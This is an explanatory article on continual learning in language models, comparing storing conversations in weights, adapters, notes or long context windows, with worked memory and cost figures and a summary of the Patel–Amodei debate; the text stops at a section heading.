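# Continual learning in language models: putting conversations into the weights or keeping them in the context window

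## What a model keeps in its weights and what it keeps in its context

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep learning after its initial training without losing what it learned before. Most commercial language models lack it. A company trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, and the model does not change as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that every conversation therefore starts fresh, and that the model changes only through separate updates, which the company trains and tests before release.

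An assistant can use what a person told it earlier in a conversation because the software sends the conversation's text to the model with each new request. This text is part of the model's context. If somebody trains the model further on the conversation, what the person said can also be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A developer might work all day with an assistant built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a conversation that runs to about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. One morning, the developer mentions once that function names in the project use snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores) and that the project's Redis server, an in-memory database, listens on port 6380 of a machine called build-2.

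### Tokens, weights and the KV cache

Software first splits the text into tokens; snake_case might become two or three. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of fixed numbers called weights, of which Qwen3-8B has about eight billion. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Whatever the model can do without instructions, from English grammar to Python syntax, comes from the weights, though nobody can generally point to the number that holds a given fact.

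The context window is the text a model can use when it produces its next token: the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or search results the software has inserted. Its length is limited, so when a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop some of the text or use compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

Information passes from one token to another through an operation called attention. For each token, each layer computes three vectors (short lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To work on the newest token, the layer compares its query q with the key kᵢ of every token up to that point, turns the comparisons into shares aᵢ that add up to one, and averages the values vᵢ by those shares:

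output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. If the developer types "connect to Redis" at noon, a query from that request can match keys from the morning's remark, and the values stored with those keys contribute to the answer.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change them. The software computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. *DUAL-BLADE* (2026), which describes a system for moving this cache to disk, explains that for each new token the model must load all the earlier key-value pairs and store one more. One pair cannot replace another, because beyond the first layer keys and values also depend on the preceding text. The digits 6380 in the morning's remark and the same digits in an error log therefore have different entries. The software also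 cannot tell in advance which entries a later question will need, so the cache grows with every token, and its size and price set the practical limit on long contexts.

A model answers in two phases, which Bachkaniwala, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stream2LLM*. In prefill, the model processes all the input text in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token adds its own pair to the cache. According to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), prefill is typically limited by the speed of arithmetic, whereas decoding spends most of its time fetching weights and cache entries from memory. Reading billions of weights to produce a single token is wasteful, so providers process many users' requests together.

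### What training does to the weights

None of this alters a weight. Training does, in small steps. Suppose the training text is a line of the developer's code that calls a function load_users, and the model currently gives that name a probability of 30% and loadUsers 60%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, so a poor prediction produces a large loss. Calculus then yields the gradient, which tells the training program, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

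new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

After one step the 30% may have become 31%.

Fine-tuning is a run of such steps on a finished model with new data. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write its aim as maximising Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is a prompt, y is the desired answer and yₜ is its t-th token. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. The training program must also store gradients and running averages for all the weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that full fine-tuning takes roughly ten times the hardware required to run the same model.

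Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method that Hu and colleagues proposed. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Only A and B receive gradient steps. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a size that occurs in Qwen3-8B, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1%. The price of the saving is that BA can shift the matrix's output in at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original and departs from it only as training proceeds. (In practice a constant factor also scales BA.)

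All the pairs of A and B together make up an adapter, and the frozen model is called the base model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. A hundred adapted versions would then take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, a saving that makes it conceivable to keep a set of weights for each user.

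In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. One developer's conversations are a small dataset by that standard. But the experiments used instruction-following and reasoning data, so they do not show that an adapter will recall a port number mentioned once.

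The training signal can come from another model or from scores instead of collected text. Distillation trains one model, the student, to give the same next-token probabilities as another, the teacher. The teacher is often larger, but it can also be an earlier version of the student, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and gradient steps make the successful attempts more probable. Each score gives the model little information. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), that amount is fixed however long the attempt was, whereas a teacher can supply a signal for every token.

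All of these methods run into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge through training on something new. A gradient step changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does, and nothing in the update itself protects those other uses. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on internal company documents, the model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a standard test of instruction following fell from 85% to 45%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its earlier behaviour. There are ways to reduce forgetting, but each has drawbacks.

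### One remark, four places

The developer's remark is in the context as soon as the developer types it. It can also be saved in notes or a searchable store outside the model, in a personal adapter, or in the weights that all users share.

| Place | When the remark is usable | Who else it affects | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live context | At once, in the same conversation | Nobody | End the conversation, or leave the text out of the next request |
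| Notes or searchable store | Usually from the next conversation, once the software loads or finds it | Nobody, or a team that shares the file | Delete the entry and any other copies |
| Personal adapter | After a training run | Nobody, as long as the adapter serves one user | Delete the adapter, or train a new one without the remark |
| Shared weights | When the retrained model goes into service | Every user | No reliable method short of returning to older weights |

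A model can use a remark in its context immediately, but it can lose the remark before a long session ends, because a compaction summary may leave it out. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a likely reason an instruction disappears after compaction is that the user gave it only in conversation. Anthropic advises putting such instructions in a file.

Claude Code keeps such notes as plain text. Users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent adds notes of its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to the developer's case, a user asks the agent to remember that the API tests need a local Redis instance. At the start of each session, the software loads the instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to the agent's notes. The agent opens the longer notes only when a task needs them. A project's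 CLAUDE.md is normally stored with the code, so the whole team shares any naming rule in it. As Anthropic acknowledges, the model may not follow a rule even when it is loaded.

The "memory" features of consumer chatbots also put text back into the context and leave the weights unchanged. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics during a chat for use in the next one and can also search old chats for relevant passages. An older version of the feature rewrote a single summary every 24 hours, so a correction could take up to a day to appear unless the user edited the summary directly.

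Text is easy to delete if the user finds every copy. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The user has to delete both, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude's saved topics also outlast the conversations they came from.

If training a personal adapter worked, Qwen3-8B would write load_users without the remark in its context, and the day's 60,000 tokens would take up no room in the window. Switching the adapter off restores the base model. Removing only the port number, say after the team has moved the server, is much harder. The numbers in A and B depend on all the training data together, so the reliable way to remove the port is to train a new adapter on data that doesn't include it.

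A provider's ordinary retraining can put information from conversations into weights that all its customers share. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on; by default it does not train on content from business, enterprise and education workspaces. The developer's taste in function names would then be mixed with everyone else's, including that of the many JavaScript programmers who write loadUsers, and would probably have little effect on the model. The address of the Redis server is of no use to other customers, and it would be a leak if the model ever repeated it to one. Removing the address from the weights is an unsolved problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a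 harmful pattern from weights. Going back to an older version of the weights does work, but the model loses everything it has learned since.

### Facts, preferences and skills

The developer's sentence contained two kinds of information. The port number is an arbitrary fact that the model can't infer from anything else in its training. A nearly correct answer is useless, and the number may change next month. Stored as a line of text, it takes up little space and is easy to find, because a request that needs it will usually mention Redis.

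A user who asks for snake_case is stating a preference between naming styles the model can already write. Storing that preference in the weights takes a modest shift in probabilities. Storing it as a note in a searchable store is more awkward, because a request to write a function that loads the user table does not mention naming, so the search may not return the note. The preference has to be in the context every time, which is a good reason to write it in a file that the software always loads.

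A skill is different because only part of it can be written down as instructions. Over several weeks, the assistant might get better at finding out why this project's tests fail at random, learning which logs to open first and which explanations to discard. The part that can't be written down shows only in a higher success rate, and a model acquires it through repeated attempts with feedback, which reinforcement learning provides.

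The training methods do not suit all three equally well. Thinking Machines holds that reinforcement learning shapes behaviour but cannot teach new knowledge well. A method that gets an assistant to write snake_case every time may therefore still fail to teach it the right port. *LoRA Without Regret* suggests why a skill may need very little room. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies at most 320,000 bits if every attempt yields one bit. The smallest possible adapter for an eight-billion-weight Llama model, at rank 1, already has three million weights. In the experiments, adapters of that size did as well at reinforcement learning as full fine-tuning. Facts are harder to teach, and even after full fine-tuning on the company's documents, Qwen3-8B scored only 43% on questions about them.

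## Keeping the whole conversation in a long context window

If the port number is in its context, a model can copy it without having learned it. The developer could therefore keep every earlier conversation and include them all in each request. Whether that works depends on how much memory the text takes up, how much compute it takes to process, and how well the model uses a single remark among a million tokens of other material.

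### How large the cache gets

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design. Each token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value that each layer stores. A head is a part of an attention layer that makes its own comparisons between tokens. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each layer, but groups of four share their keys and values, which leaves 8 key-value heads and a cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. The configuration file that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes gives 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With two bytes per number:

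2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

The developer's 60,000-token day of conversation therefore needs 8.8 GB, though as plain text it would take up roughly a quarter of a megabyte. The model's files, which hold everything it learned in training, take up 16.4 GB in Qwen's repository, so one day of one person's conversation needs more than half as much space. The morning's remark about snake_case and Redis, at perhaps 30 tokens, accounts for 4.4 MB.

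The cache becomes larger than the weights after about 111,000 tokens, late on the second day. Qwen gives the length of the native context window as 32,768 tokens, which fills up soon after lunch on the first day. YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position signals so that it can handle longer texts, extends the window to 131,072 tokens, which lasts a little over two days.

### Making the cache smaller

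Larger models of 2026 need far less cache than this small one. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the main techniques in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In DeepSeek V4, one vector serves as both key and value, which halves the cache. The model also merges neighbouring tokens into weighted sums, keeping one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. The latest 128 tokens stay unmerged, so the model still sees recent text exactly. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, calculate that the cache takes 9.62 GiB at about a million tokens, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model of the same depth built like DeepSeek's previous one. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the cache is about 2% of what a conventional design with 8 key-value heads would need.

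*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes an open-weight model with 552 billion weights in its main network, a context window of one million tokens and a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token. According to the published settings, only four of the model's 40 layers store long-range entries, and the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry contains 512 four-bit numbers, which take up 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and a search key of 128 numbers, which takes up 68 bytes with its own. The total is therefore 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token. This excludes a small cache of fixed size for the latest 128 tokens.

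| Model | Cache per token | The developer's day (60,000 tokens) | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 147 KB | 8.8 GB | 147 GB, far beyond its window |
| Design of DeepSeek V3.2, 16-bit | 86 KB | 5.2 GB | 86 GB |
| DeepSeek V4, 16-bit | 9.9 KB | 0.6 GB | 9.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.05 GB | 0.9 GB |

DeepSeek trains its models with this compression, so nobody can add it to Qwen3-8B by changing a setting. Merging entries also makes the cache less precise than an ordinary one. If the digits of the port number share an entry with neighbouring tokens, the model has to recover them from a weighted sum.

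Other designs stop the growth entirely in some layers. According to the developers of SGLang, another program for running models, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has layers with a fixed-size state that is overwritten as the model processes text. Those layers need the same amount of computation per token however long the text is. But a fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of detail, so these layers must lose some information as the text grows.

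### How processing costs grow

A longer context makes both phases of answering take more computation. During prefill, multiplying by the weights takes the same number of operations for every token, about 14 billion in Qwen3-8B. Each token must also be compared with all earlier ones, which takes more operations as the context grows. By around the 24,000th token, the comparisons take as many operations as the multiplication by the weights. Prefill of the full 60,000 tokens takes about 1.9 quadrillion operations, or about five seconds on a GPU (the type of chip that runs the model) that sustains 400 trillion a second. Two days of text take about three times as long as one, because the work of multiplying by the weights doubles and the number of comparisons quadruples.

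Decoding slows because the GPU has to read more from memory for each new token. For a single user of Qwen3-8B, the weights and the cache total 16.4 GB in the morning and 25.2 GB by evening, so the evening's answers arrive at about two thirds of the morning's speed. The cache also takes up memory that would otherwise hold other users' requests.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an architecture that avoids much of this growth. A small component called an indexer scores the stored entries against the current query, and attention uses only the 512 with the highest scores. One layer in the upper half of the network still searches the entire context, but later indexers search only a pool of at most 16,384 candidates from that layer, so their work stops growing with the length of the text. When the context grows 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each decoded token rises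 by only a quarter. Prefill also takes less computation, because the upper half of the network derives its long-range cache from the output of the lower half. Most of the input can therefore skip the upper layers, and the model uses 8 billion weights per input token instead of the 16 billion it uses in decoding.

### Prompt caching and what it costs

Most of the prefill work in a long conversation is repeated. Suppose the developer sends 100 requests a day and each adds 600 tokens. The software sends the whole conversation each time, so over the day the model receives about 3 million tokens it has already processed. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache after each answer and loads it when the next request begins with the same text.

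The match must be exact from the first token, because each key and value depends on everything before it. If the developer corrects the port number in a file that the software loads at the start of the context, the cache can't be reused from that point on, and the model has to process the rest of the day's text again. Assistants can therefore keep more of the cache by putting stable text first and adding new material at the end. Compaction also discards most of the cache, because the summary is new text.

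According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens $40. A million tokens read from the cache cost $0.20, a fortieth of the input price. The developer's 3 million repeated tokens would cost about $24 a day without caching and 59 cents with it. The discount was smaller in October 2025, when Anthropic's price list put cache reads at a tenth of the input price. *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, by the software vendor eesel AI, traces the drop to the release of Fable 5.1, when the price of a million cached tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.25.

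On the same list from October 2025, storing a cache cost 1.25 times the input price for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. The five-minute cache pays for itself the first time the software reuses it and the one-hour cache the second time, but neither lasts overnight. If the developer added 60,000 tokens a day and deleted nothing, a million-token window would fill in 17 working days. From then on, 100 requests a day would cost about $20 daily in cache reads at the prices of Fable 5.2, plus at least $8 each time the cache had expired and the model had to process everything again.

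A provider can keep a cache longer by moving it from the GPU's fast but scarce memory to the server's main memory or a solid-state drive, then loading it when the user returns. An ordinary drive that reads 7 GB a second would load the 8.8 GB for Qwen3-8B in a little over a second, compared with five seconds for a new prefill. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the day's 53 MB would take less than a hundredth of a second.

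DeepSeek keeps the long-range cache of V4.1-Flash on drives or in server memory for at least 72 hours. The cache for the latest 128 tokens is no longer needed once the user has moved on to the next turn, yet in V4 it took up nearly half of the stored data. DeepSeek now keeps it for a few minutes in a tenth of each server's main memory. If it has expired, the model rebuilds it by processing the last 128 tokens again. The rebuilt cache is only approximate, because an exact reconstruction through all 40 layers would require processing 5,120 tokens, but DeepSeek found that this hardly affected answer quality.

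### Does the model use what is in its window?

Storing a million tokens efficiently is of little use if the model overlooks most of them. In February 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel mentioned reports that models get worse at considering their full context once it grows much beyond 128,000 tokens. Amodei said that quality may drop if a company serves a model to users at a much longer context length than it used in training.

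Qwen3-8B with YaRN, for example, runs at up to four times its native length. DeepSeek instead trained V4.1-Flash at long lengths, using sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first three quarters of its training data and up to a million for the rest. The company found that allowing a million tokens of context during reinforcement learning kept improving the model's results on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work. This supports Amodei's view that training at long lengths helps.

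The scores on questions about long texts are less impressive. On LongBench-V2, a benchmark of such questions, DeepSeek measured 44.7% for the base version of V4-Flash, 45.2% for V4.1-Flash and 51.5% for the much larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash matched its predecessor with a quarter of the cache, but it also had about twice as many weights and better training data, which may have made up for some damage from the compression. A single average also doesn't show at what length accuracy begins to fall. The developer can conclude from these results that a model can run with a million tokens and gain from them on some tasks, but not that it will find one port number among them.

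The indexer adds a way to fail that ordinary attention doesn't have. When the developer asks for a connection to Redis, a layer can use the morning's remark about the port only if the entry for that remark is among the 512 that the indexer selects. DeepSeek warns that selection errors could cause failures in situations it has not tested.

### Summaries, notes and search

A conversation that never ends will outgrow any context window. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, is the crudest remedy because the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Each later summary starts from the previous one, so the reason does not come back.

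Notes are more useful when someone writes them with later work in mind. The file that the software always loads might contain the naming rule and the location of a page about the test servers. That page would explain why the team moved Redis to port 6380.

If a model has a million-token window and half of it is reserved for the task at hand, such a file could grow by 2,000 tokens a day for 250 working days, or about a year, with the model always seeing all of it. Within that year the provider will have released several new models, each of which can read the old notes and perhaps shorten them. This is an advantage of text over a KV cache, which a model with different weights can't use, and over an adapter, which fits only its own base model. With Qwen3-8B, if 25,000 tokens of the native window go to the task, the file would fill the remaining 8,000 in four days.

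The estimate assumes that the model writes good notes, which is difficult. The model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from information any fresh copy would already have, and predict how a reader without its experience will understand a sentence. It also has to ignore notes that are irrelevant to the current request. A company could train for this with reinforcement learning. The model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would attempt other tasks with those notes in its context. The reward would be the fresh copy's score minus a penalty for length. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. AI companies already have a reason to work on this, because writing a good compaction summary requires the same ability.

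Retrieval removes the need to decide what to keep. The software stores everything, divides it into passages and, for each request, puts the few that match best into the context. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 survey of the field, researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2020, and it is now widely used, including for web search in ChatGPT and Gemini. DeepSeek's indexer does something similar inside the model, but it searches again for every token the model produces, while a retrieval system usually searches before the model begins to answer. Retrieval works for the port number but much less well for debugging experience, because the lesson from twenty failed test runs may not appear in any one passage.

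### Can a full window replace learning on the job?

Patel's June essay argues that all of this falls short of what an employee does. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, for tasks such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models' work at five out of ten. It bothered him most that the models didn't get better. A human editor notices small things, practises and improves over months, but a model has no way to take in general feedback. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student plays once and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student who has never held the instrument reads the notes and tries. He thinks no set of notes would be good enough for this to work.

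Patel's analogy is a stronger argument against notes than against long contexts. A student in his story gets only the teacher's instructions, but a model with the full conversation in its context window also has the earlier attempts and the reactions to them. Patel's own experience supports this. When he wrote essays with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs. The model was picking up his style from the context, and the improvement disappeared because the session ended.

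In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job matters but disputes that machines would need a different kind of process to do it. He suggests that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree and thinks they are shrinking. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks. He also finds it plausible that better continual learning will come from building on what models already do in context.

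Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* with an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist there described having to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. He argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, every job contains hundreds of such small judgements, and nobody will build a training pipeline for each. He also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things at work. He expected a first version of continual learning within a year, and human-level continual learning five to ten years after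 that.

A reader's comment under the same essay suggests that practice in enough different environments might teach a model to adapt to new situations, taking notes as it goes. If so, the companies' spending on environments would not be evidence against learning in context. Amodei made nearly the same argument in Patel's interview two months later. He said the aim is to get models to generalise, as they did when companies began training them on a broad range of internet text. He recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

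Amodei mainly argued that broad training and learning in context may together be enough. He called learning in context somewhat weaker and more short-term than what people do on the job, but said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. That is about right for reading. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 67 hours, or a little over eight working days, to read a million words. But a million tokens falls short of Patel's standard of an editor with six months of experience, since six months of the developer's conversations come to about 7.5 million tokens.

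Amodei considers extending context windows from one million tokens to many millions an engineering problem, since companies have to train at longer lengths and find room for the KV cache. Developments since the interview support his view on storage. Six months of conversation, or 7.5 million tokens, would take up 1.1 TB in Qwen3-8B's cache and 6.7 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, although the DeepSeek model's window is limited to one million tokens. Storing the conversation is easier than getting a model to use it well, and these figures don't show that a model would draw on all those tokens the way an editor draws on six months of work.

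Amodei's best evidence was software development. He argued that a new employee may need six months to understand a codebase, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel objected that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is written down in it, and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei answered that Patel had conceded that the context window is enough when the knowledge is available as text. Patel also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on repositories they knew well, felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. The study used tools from early 2025, and Amodei said the gains within Anthropic were unmistakable.

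Amodei said that a model able to operate a computer would gather the video editor's unwritten knowledge by watching earlier interviews, going through the history of edits, reading the audience's comments and asking the staff. This seems plausible for much of what an editor knows about Patel's taste, but harder for the macrophages unless the laboratory keeps labelled slides. Amodei guessed that there was about an even chance of an AI matching the six-month editor within one to three years. He added that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving the problem in a year or two. Others in the field were just as divided. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel.

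Both men assume that a model could learn a job from its context if the context held the right text. A more fundamental objection is that the right text wouldn't be enough. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, began with random weights and became an expert over a very large number of games, with each improvement in its weights building on the last. A language model with frozen weights would have to achieve the same by processing text. During training it learned to predict what people write, so it can imitate a beginner and an expert. But to imitate the process that turns a beginner into an expert, it would have to run a second learning system, with all its changing weights, inside its own fixed computations. On this view, a longer window doesn't help, just as no amount of text in the context of GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, would make it perform like a model of today.

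One reply is that learning in context may approximate Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs possible explanations by how well they fit the evidence, and that such a general procedure could in principle learn anything. But it can only choose among explanations the model can represent, and the argument from AlphaZero is that a truly new field lies outside them. If so, a frozen model learns well when the material is close to what it already knows, and less well the further the material is from that. The developer's project is close, since it uses a familiar language and database in an unfamiliar combination, and very little of it would require concepts that Qwen3-8B lacks. The objection has more force against Amodei's larger hope of a data centre full of AI researchers who develop new sciences, because their later work would have to build on ideas that weren't in any model's training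 data.

Another reply is that a model could work around the limit by learning as much as it can in context, using what it has learned to produce training data, and passing that data to a program that updates its weights. The next version would start with what the previous one had learned and could learn more. This would be continual learning in the full sense, but the context window would be only its first stage, and the lasting change would still come from training.

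## Serving many users from one copy of the weights

If a program retrained Qwen3-8B on a developer's conversations, the developer would have weights that nobody else uses. Providers avoid this mainly because of cost, though they also have safety reasons for keeping weights fixed. When a GPU decodes many users' requests together, it can read the weights from memory once for all of them, but only if they use the same weights. Private weights for every user would multiply the memory a provider needs, and the GPU would have to read each user's weights separately. The strength of this cost argument depends on the size of the model, the length of the conversations and how many of the weights the training changes.

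### One reading for many users

The H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory and reads it at 4.8 terabytes a second, according to NVIDIA's *H200 GPU*. Reading Qwen3-8B's 16.4 GB of weights therefore takes 3.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.015 milliseconds, since the GPU can perform roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (NVIDIA advertises twice that, for matrices in which half the entries are zero.) With a single user, the GPU can produce at most 293 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

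Batching gives those units something to do. The program stacks the lists of numbers for many users' newest tokens into one table and multiplies the whole table by each weight matrix as it arrives from memory. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, work out how many tokens it takes before arithmetic needs as long as reading. Multiplying b tokens by a matrix with h rows and n columns takes 2bhn operations. Reading the matrix at two bytes per weight means moving 2hn bytes. If the chip performs F operations and reads B bytes a second, the two times are equal when

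2bhn / F = 2hn / B, and therefore b = F / B

The threshold is 156 tokens for NVIDIA's older A100 and about 206 for the H200. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates around 300 for the H100. Up to the threshold, another user adds almost nothing to the time a step takes, apart from the time to read that user's KV cache.

In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured how batching affects decoding speed. When they raised the batch from 1 to 32 short sequences, a decoding step went from 11 milliseconds to 13, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer sequences, the same increase in batch size took the step from 17 milliseconds to 34, so the GPU produced only 16 times as many.

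Batching makes tokens much cheaper. In an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip start-up MatX, used a rent of about $2 an hour for a GPU. At that rate, ignoring the caches, a million tokens from Qwen3-8B would cost about $1.90 for a lone user and one cent in a batch of 200. Pope said that serving a large model without batching can cost a thousand times as much. Users don't wait long for a batch, because the GPU starts a new step about every 20 milliseconds with whatever requests are ready. A request that has just missed a step gets its next token within about 40 milliseconds.

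### A private copy for each user

All this depends on every user's tokens being multiplied by the same matrix. If each user has different weights, the GPU must read a different matrix for each user's token, and eight users together get no more tokens per second than one user would. An H200 can hold eight copies of Qwen3-8B, which leaves less than 10 GB for caches, or about 66,000 tokens across all eight users. A million private copies would take up 16.4 petabytes, and keeping them all in GPU memory at once would require 125,000 H200s.

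It wouldn't need them all at once, though. Even if the model wrote all 60,000 of the developer's daily tokens itself, running it with private weights would keep a GPU busy for less than five minutes a day. Between requests, the server could keep the weights in main memory, then load them back onto the GPU in a third of a second at 50 GB a second. At $2 an hour for the GPU, a day with 100 such loads would cost about 16 cents, compared with 3 or 4 cents for shared weights in a batch of users with similar conversations. Private weights are therefore feasible for a model this small, but wasteful. The extra cost would matter to a provider with millions of free users, but might not matter to a company paying for a developer's tools.

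Training a model takes more memory than running it. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. In a typical set-up, each weight takes two bytes, its gradient another two, a more precise copy of the weight four, and the two averages four each. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 131 GB for Qwen3-8B, which nearly fills an H200 before the program has stored any intermediate results for the training text. The provider can discard most of this after training, but during training each user needs almost a whole GPU.

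### How expert routing changes the numbers

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Instead of one big feed-forward network per layer, they have many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes one such model, from China, with a trillion weights, and each token uses 32 billion of them. A layer has 384 experts, and the router picks eight for each token, which also goes through one expert that all tokens share. According to a second fact sheet with the same title, the routed experts' weights take four bits each. With their scaling factors and the rest of the model at 16 bits, the model takes about 600 GB.

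Routing saves arithmetic, but it divides the batch among the experts. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. A batch of 156 tokens would keep an A100 fully occupied with a conventional model, but here it gives each expert only 39 tokens on average. The chip then reaches 25% of its potential, and it would need a batch of 624 tokens to be fully occupied. Kimi K2.5 sends each token to one in every 48 of its routed experts. To keep H200s fully occupied, it would need about 9,900 simultaneous requests with 16-bit weights, or about 2,800 with four-bit weights, which are quicker to read.

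The amount of weight data read per step doesn't shrink in proportion either. Each request uses only eight routed experts per layer, but different requests use different ones. If the router chose at random, 100 requests would use 88% of the experts and 200 would use more than 98%. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the same growth in DeepSeek V3, from 37 billion weights for one request to nearly all 671 billion for a large batch. With 200 requests, the GPUs serving Kimi K2.5 read almost all of the 600 GB at every step, and the average routed expert processes four tokens.

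Many providers run batches smaller than the sizes recommended above, because customers also pay for speed. GPUs that share a model have to exchange intermediate results, which takes longer as the batch grows. Epoch AI estimates that with a batch of 300 on eight H100s, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 would spend 2.7 milliseconds per step on the exchanges for its feed-forward networks alone. One provider was serving that model at about 5 milliseconds per token in total. At such speeds, an expert model loses much of its advantage. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for short texts, a model that uses an eighth of its experts costs about as much to decode as a conventional model half its size.

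A private copy of Kimi K2.5 takes up about 600 GB, far more than a private copy of Qwen3-8B. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, so it can hold only one. Its owner's requests would read roughly 35 GB per token, which takes the server about a millisecond, but the remaining 565 GB would occupy memory while the GPUs weren't using them. A million copies would need 600 petabytes of storage. Training one with Adam would take 16 terabytes of memory, as much as 114 H200s have.

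### Long conversations take up private memory too

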